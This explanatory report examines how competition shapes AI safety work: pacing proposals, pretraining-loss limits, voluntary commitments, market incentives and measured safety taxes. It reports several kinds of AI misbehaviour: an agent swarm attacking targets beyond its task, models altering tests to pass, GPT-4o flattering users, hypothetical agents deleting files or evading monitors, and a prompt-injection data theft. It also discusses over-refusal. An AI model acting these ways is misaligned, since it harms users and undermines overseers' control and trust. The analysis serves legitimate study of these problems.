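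Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

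He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models, he argues, are full of such lessons, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Competition would still make it costly for one company to take that time alone. His plan accordingly has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
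2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

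His second essay, published on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, proposes legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

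Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how far these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. His figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and he stresses that they are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
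| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both judgements can be right, because the delay could lose Anthropic customers while barely postponing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's researchers kept improving their methods during the delay, so the later run can use better methods.

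Lifland also doubts that a national slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Their essay did not name any outside organisation that had verified the pause.

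### Pretraining loss as a common limit

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a more specific way to coordinate. Developers would agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Testers give the model a text it has not seen, split into N tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ at position i, then

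loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss is better, and e^(−loss) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%.

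Publishing these figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because they help competitors see where it stands. They also show that there may be little time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

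In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

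The second drawback is that developers could cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, and so look less advanced than it was.

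Kaplan's third objection, the most important for safety research, is that developers who may not pretrain beyond a certain point will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. For example, a model rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to alter the tests, and could carry that habit into other work. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

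Competition makes this substitution likely. A limit on one route to better models leaves the commercial incentive in place, so companies move compute and staff to the next best route, and nothing directs those resources to safety research. A cap on all capability compute, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would leave companies fewer ways around it. However, Kaplan's argument counts mainly against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and had himself named progress outside pretraining as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple limit on loss would do some good, though less than other proposals.

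Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it is averaged over tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum of −ln p over the passage is 900 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its model's loss is 0.69, and that model seems to have reached the range Pachocki worries about. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this would be easy. Each company has also measured loss on its own private code, so the published curves cannot be compared directly.

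Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The technical case for this is good, and the proposal also suits Anthropic. Zarkesh expects every company's preferences to reflect its competitive position to some degree, and suggests that OpenAI may well think a limit based on loss would favour it. He still calls OpenAI's decision to publish "a true olive branch", because the company had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Anthropic reciprocated within two weeks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz had urged Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI's example.

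Such exchanges matter because, in the formal models, rivals restrain themselves more easily when each can see what the other is doing. Loss curves show a company's activities only roughly, and only after it has trained a model and chosen to publish the result.

### Which commitments bind anyone

These proposals are almost entirely voluntary for companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism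 and police yourselves."

The main commitments and proposals stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Under way | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic only |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for all companies | Proposed for legislation | Nobody yet |
| Common limits based on pretraining loss | Proposed | Nobody yet |
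| White House accord | Signed | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's attorney general |

SB 53 comes closest to making companies keep their safety pledges. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties if they don't. But a developer may amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. A company under pressure from rivals could therefore legally weaken its pledges.

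Voluntary commitments can still have some force, because breaking one embarrasses the company and may drive away staff, and embedded evaluators would probably notice. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework for the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. The history of its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that concern for reputation will make a company explain why it retreated from a commitment, but won't always prevent the retreat.

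### Why these cases are hard to generalise from

Failures attract more attention than programmes that continue. Suppose AI companies run 40 safety programmes and cut 10. If journalists cover eight of the cuts but only three of the 30 surviving programmes, 73% of the stories are about cuts, although only 25% of the programmes were cut. Someone who knew the industry only from the news would think that most safety programmes are cut.

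Some failures also stay hidden. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Nobody outside a company hears about a safety project that managers rejected when it was proposed, or one that a researcher never proposed because it seemed hopeless. The public cases could therefore overstate or understate how often competition harms safety work.

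Motives are even harder to establish. An executive who cuts a safety team to save money for a product has an incentive to call it a reorganisation. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise may find it convenient to blame competitors. Former employees know more than outsiders, but people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, and those who stay usually own shares in the company. Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. Colleagues who think he is wrong may be underestimating theirs too, and he may have acquired new biases since leaving.

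A better method is to choose the cases before knowing how they turn out. Anthropic's roadmap allows this on a small scale, because the company reports on every goal it has published. Between April and October 2026 it completed four goals: choosing its ambitious security projects, a report on data retention, a roadmap for policymakers, and an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. It finished the last more than two months early. It broadly completed a fifth goal, the first phase of the security projects, after postponing it by four and a half months. It retired a sixth, on keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, after doing less adversarial testing of its alignment arguments than it had intended.

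That is a far better record than Superalignment and the abandoned pause would suggest. But Anthropic chose the goals itself and judged whether it had met them, and none of the six required it to delay a model.

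## Which safety work customers and investors reward

Safety work is easier to protect from competition when somebody will pay for it. A company that makes its model more reliable gets back some of the cost through higher prices or extra customers, but it earns nothing directly from a study that makes people other than its customers safer. The threat from competition should therefore depend largely on who benefits from the work.

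### Who gains from five kinds of work

One way to tell whether customers reward a safety project is to ask whether they would pay less if they learned the developer had cancelled it. A bank that uses a model to answer account holders' questions would care if the developer stopped trying to reduce false answers, but it probably wouldn't change supplier if the developer stopped studying whether future models will hide their goals from testers.

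| Work | Who gains most | Would customers pay less without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing false answers | The buyer | Yes |
| Following instructions more closely | The buyer | Yes |
| Stopping attackers from hijacking a customer's AI agent | The buyer, and people whose data the agent handles | Yes, if they know about the attacks |
| Refusing to help make biological weapons | Outsiders | Seldom, and some would pay more for fewer refusals |
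| Studying whether future models could escape human control | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Hardly ever |

Customers' willingness to pay for resistance to misuse depends on who would be harmed. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's passport details to a thief. This hurts the agency, so it will pay for protection. When the user is the one trying to do harm, the victim is someone else, so customers have less reason to pay for a safeguard. Its main effect on them is to inconvenience honest users, such as biologists whose questions look suspicious.

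According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying in September to loosen some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers had complained about how often the models refused. That may have been right if most of the refusals were mistakes. But the feedback is one-sided, because people whom a safeguard has protected from an attack don't know about it and so can't tell the developer.

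Customer pressure can also improve a safeguard. Anthropic initially required businesses to let it store their data so that it could check for misuse. It then introduced a system, similar to one OpenAI had previewed, that monitors use without storing the data. If the new system catches as much misuse as the old one, customers' objections have made the safeguard less of a commercial disadvantage without reducing safety.

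The safety work that customers reward can change as products change. When models only answered questions, a model that pursued the wrong goal was mostly a research problem. A business that lets an agent work unsupervised for a day has a direct interest in whether the agent deletes files to finish sooner, so some research on loss of control now has commercial value. Customers' interest covers failures they can see or imagine happening to them, but not a model that behaves perfectly for every customer and would behave differently only if it had a chance to take control.

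Safety work can be underfunded even when it has a buyer, because in Tsoy's model the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Customers reward what they notice and like, which isn't always good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please the user at the expense of honesty. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans or congratulated someone for stopping their medication.

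OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers using a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

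A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings with weight k, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5k
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9k.

The flattering answer scores higher once k, the weight the developer gives to users' approval, is greater than 0.5. Even if nobody wants a flattering model, a developer who gives approval slightly too much weight will train the model toward flattery in every conversation where the same trade-off appears.

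Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the expert testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

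Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* in November 2025 that users of a new version of ChatGPT had been more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had found that version too eager to validate people. Daily return is closely tied to future revenue, so OpenAI faced a fairly direct choice between a commercial signal and a safety concern, and it followed the commercial signal.

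OpenAI changed the standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the model's previous version the next day. The company said the update had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about their mental health. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when comparisons between user groups looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models early.

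The correction took only three days because the fault was embarrassing and anyone with an account could see it. Users would not share a similar number of screenshots if a model concealed dangerous behaviour from its testers. The commercial pressure also returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that managers treated a safer model as a possible commercial weakness, though not that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to meet the goal.

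### What Anthropic told investors

On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic tells investors that the law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit of developing advanced AI responsibly. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

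Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to close a safety programme. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce its staff's wealth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. How well the structure protects unprofitable safety work depends mostly on the founders.

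Anthropic is fairly open about the conflict between commercial success and safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's statement that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic concedes that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in an amendment to its IPO filing a week later, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its safety policy attaches extra requirements to that threshold, so investors have notice that the policy may soon impose costs.

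Anthropic also lists its safety positions as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Mowshowitz, the company presents recursive self-improvement as its core business plan, says it will lose to rivals without it, and is unwilling to pace development alone. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to play down that willingness, whether or not it intends to make the sacrifices.

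Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is because a registration statement is meant to tell potential shareholders how they could lose money. Harm to outsiders matters in such a document when it would also hurt the company. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes lists the ways misbehaving AI agents could hurt the company: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

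Investors have a reason to support work that prevents ordinary accidents, but much less reason to spend money on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, and they would probably lose those no matter which company caused the disaster.

Anthropic's IPO reveals little about what investors think of safety. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened 34% higher the next day. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so investors may have valued its safety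 work, ignored it, or paid less because of it and still wanted the shares. These possibilities can't be separated without a similar company that lacks Anthropic's mission, and there isn't one.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business or political pressure. Nobody can check that promise until Anthropic misses a target while deciding whether to pause a release.

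### The revenue at stake in a refusal

In its dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic refused to remove a ban on mass domestic surveillance. The ban benefits people whom the government might otherwise watch, but the customer was the Defense Department, which wanted it removed.

The department had awarded Anthropic a two-year contract in July 2025 worth at most $200 million. Rijo's figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute came to a head, so the contract was worth less than four days' revenue. By the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion, it was worth little more than one day's. Anthropic would have lost little revenue by refusing if only the contract had been at stake.

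*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump responded in February by saying he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The supply chain designation then threatened sales to private companies too. Anthropic warns in the filing that, however the litigation ends, customers may delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. Losing 20 of them would cost at least $200 million a year, as much as the full two-year contract.

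The courts haven't settled the dispute. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. But in September, a divided appeals panel let the designation stand. Anthropic now wants the full appeals court to reconsider.

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the dispute didn't cripple it. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, or the refusal might have attracted some customers, and the public figures can't separate these effects. They do show that a large customer can punish a refusal by threatening far more of a company's revenue than its own contract is worth. A smaller company with the same principles might not have survived the designation.

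Amodei counts the dispute among several safety measures that were commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his list, which includes supporting SB 53, filtering biology content strictly, delaying the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Most of these measures protect outsiders, which fits the idea that such work needs a company willing to lose money. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, whose own list includes Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals, its decision to drop the promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

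### Price and customisation

Many businesses choose a model for reasons other than safety. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The chairs found that startups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *The Record* ("US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

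Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all publish open-weight models, received overall grades of D− or F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. If buyers cared strongly about a developer's research on catastrophic risk, those grades should put them off. But the chairs wanted to show that Chinese models are a security threat, and a few prominent adopters don't show how most companies choose. Some buyers may also choose open-weight models for another kind of safety, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' data to anyone and can train the model to make fewer mistakes in its own business.

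A user who can customise a model by retraining it can usually remove its refusals as well. Giving buyers this control therefore takes away a safeguard for other people, which depended on the developer keeping the weights private.

Businesses have also become more careful about price. A survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, described in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), found that the value they expected from AI "didn't arrive". Disappointed buyers will look more closely at cheaper models, and thinner margins leave developers less money for safeguards their customers don't want.

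### The case that safety is a commercial advantage

Some alignment researchers think this picture is too pessimistic and compare safety work to clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 now. People dismissed them for decades as an expensive luxury, but public research money, supportive policy and large-scale production cut the cost until buyers with no interest in the climate wanted them. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, decided to switch to renewable electricity because it expected lower and more stable costs.

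Safety could follow the same path, as RLHF already has, because developers adopted it to make better products. Other methods may too. For example, training a model to criticise flawed answers can also make it better at solving problems. Early investment would make expensive techniques cheaper, and any findings developers shared would help the whole industry. On this view, governments should fund neglected alignment ideas, much as the US defence research agency DARPA funds high-risk research, and let the market spread whatever works.

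The argument that customers and investors reward safety work is strong for the first three rows of the table. A model that does what its user wants is a better product, and a politician who dislikes regulation can support this work without accepting any claim about catastrophe. Supporters of the argument don't say that every safety technique is profitable. They also concede that today's profitable methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may be better at evading oversight.

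But unlike solar power, much safety research doesn't replace anything that customers already buy. Solar power runs a refrigerator exactly as well as coal power, so buyers switch once it is cheaper. A study of whether models deceive their testers is more like equipment that removes carbon dioxide from a power station's chimney. Engineers can make the equipment cheaper, but installing it will always cost more than leaving it out, and it doesn't improve the electricity. A power company will normally install it only if someone pays for the carbon or the law requires it.

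Companies may get some reward for safety research through a better reputation, especially a company like Anthropic, whose brand depends on safety. But customers can't easily tell careful research from good publicity, so a company might get most of the reputation for a fraction of the cost. Public funding doesn't rely on customers, but a government would have to tell real safety work from capability research relabeled as safety, a problem that auditors of compute also face.

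### How liability and regulation could create a buyer

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product and lets an injured customer or bystander claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The claimant must still generally show that a defect caused the damage. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

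Liability for harm should lead AI companies to spend more on preventing moderate accidents, but it gives them too little incentive to prevent the largest ones. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $1.5 billion. A safety programme that costs $3 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the company's expected liability by only $0.75 billion, so investors interested only in profit would reject it.

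Insurance doesn't close this gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another remedy, in which courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay in advance for disasters whose damages they could never pay afterward.

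In the example, the company does not pay for $8.5 billion of the harm expected each year. If the same weakness also causes a near miss every two years on average, an extra $17 billion in damages per near miss would make up the difference. A programme that halved both risks would then save the company $5 billion a year, and the $3 billion would be well spent. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the extra damages would never be charged if the catastrophe came without any near misses first.

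Regulation can require safety work before anyone gets hurt. If a developer had to produce convincing evidence before release that its model can't evade monitoring, it would need research on evasion to bring the model to market, and its product team would want that research to succeed. The team would also want to provide the least demanding evidence the regulator would accept, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on how well the regulator could recognise a weak test. Government purchasing can have a similar effect. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an agency could also refuse models whose developers hadn't allowed independent safety tests.

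A rule that applied only to American developers would raise their costs and make Chinese open-weight models even cheaper by comparison. Lawmakers could avoid some of this disadvantage by also making businesses liable for the harm that the models they use do to others. A delivery company that might have to compensate people harmed by a model would have a reason to ask how its supplier tests for dangerous behaviour, wherever the supplier is based.

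## Experiments on what safety methods cost in performance

A developer can adopt a safety method without help from customers or regulators if the method barely reduces a model's performance. Researchers estimate the reduction by comparing a model with and without the method, which isolates the method's effect much better than studying a company's accounts or history does. However, most of these experiments test one method at a time, often on models far smaller than the best commercial ones.

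A safety method may make a model score lower on useful tasks, need more computation for each answer, or wrongly refuse harmless requests. It may also slow development by using up staff, data or training time. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a good result on one doesn't show that its drawbacks are small overall.

### Human preferences and correct steps

InstructGPT is the classic example of a safety method lowering task scores. OpenAI made this forerunner of ChatGPT by training GPT-3 on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this training lowered GPT-3's scores on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of common sense and a test of French-to-English translation. The training rewarded the model for giving answers that people liked, but not for keeping its other skills.

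OpenAI's researchers then alternated the preference training with more of the original pretraining. This greatly reduced the performance losses but did not eliminate them, and people liked the answers just as much.

The lower scores did not mean a worse product. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two collections of public benchmark tasks, and people liked those versions much less than InstructGPT. A fall in benchmark scores can therefore overstate what customers lose. (Researchers still dispute whether training on human preferences sped up AI development as a whole.)

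Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a safety method raised scores on maths problems. They had a model based on GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, and a separate reward model pick the best one. They trained one reward model only on whether final answers were right, and another to judge every step, using 800,000 labels that people had given to the steps of 75,000 solutions. Safety researchers like feedback on steps because it favours reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for its answers may reach them by faulty reasoning.

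In "Let's Verify Step by Step", the reward model trained to judge each step picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 difficult test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback differed, and the model that judged steps again did better. They called the result a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt the method.

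This method took more human work to develop, because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem but people had to judge the steps. The researchers did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how this feedback would have changed its reasoning. Even when a safety method raises accuracy, developers can still choose one that needs no human labels. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek taught its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason using rewards that simple rules could calculate.

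### Safety training on reasoning models

Reasoning models such as R1 write out a long line of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train such a model to refuse harmful requests. It mainly tested s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an open model with 32 billion parameters to reason.

They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version of the data, called DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought came before each refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model saw long reasoning about each question. They then measured accuracy on three tests of maths and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully:

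| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Learning to reason had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but it also left the model less accurate than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain cost only 7 points of accuracy and removed about half of the harmful answers. (The AIME has 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three.)

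The pattern was less consistent for two other reasoning models built on the same base. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points and made harmful answers rare. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, the other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues describe a seemingly unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety, but SafeChain made LIMO less accurate without making it safer.

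This training was also cruder than what a commercial developer would use. The data contained only harmful questions and refusals, so nothing rewarded the model for continuing to solve maths problems. DirectRefusal probably also trained the model to think only briefly about any question. Mixing in ordinary problems, much as OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, should reduce the loss in performance.

The safety gain is also hard to judge. The paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, which many users would reasonably expect a model to answer. The experiment did not measure how often the retrained models refused harmless requests. The retraining added very little to development costs, taking 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips.

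Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of these attempts, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and shortening the reasoning in the safety data. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can verify. It counts a safety tax only if the model reasons worse than before safety training, so the tax can be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods available by then reduced the loss but left a slight one.

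Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest commercial models because it requires the version of each model from before safety training, which companies rarely release. The developers could publish the comparison themselves, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### Putting a filter around the model

A developer can use separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs without changing how the model reasons. Instead of lowering task scores, this requires more computation and leads to more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which is trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content and blocks attempts to get dangerous information.

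On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed for answers by 23.7%. Anthropic had already reduced both effects, partly by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model.

An average increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals can affect a few users much more than the rest. If biologists accounted for 1% of conversations and all of the extra refusals, the classifiers would block 38% of their conversations. Some of those refusals might be correct, but a company that sells to biology laboratories would have a serious problem.

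The increase in computation could be a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, where a batch of answers cost $1.00 to compute and sold for $1.30, it would cut the margin from $0.30 to about $0.06.

Anthropic reduced both drawbacks further within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, including the older one, which checked questions and answers separately. In the best design, a linear probe first checks every conversation by calculating a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced while writing. Only suspicious conversations get a more thorough check, which combines the probe with a separate classifier.

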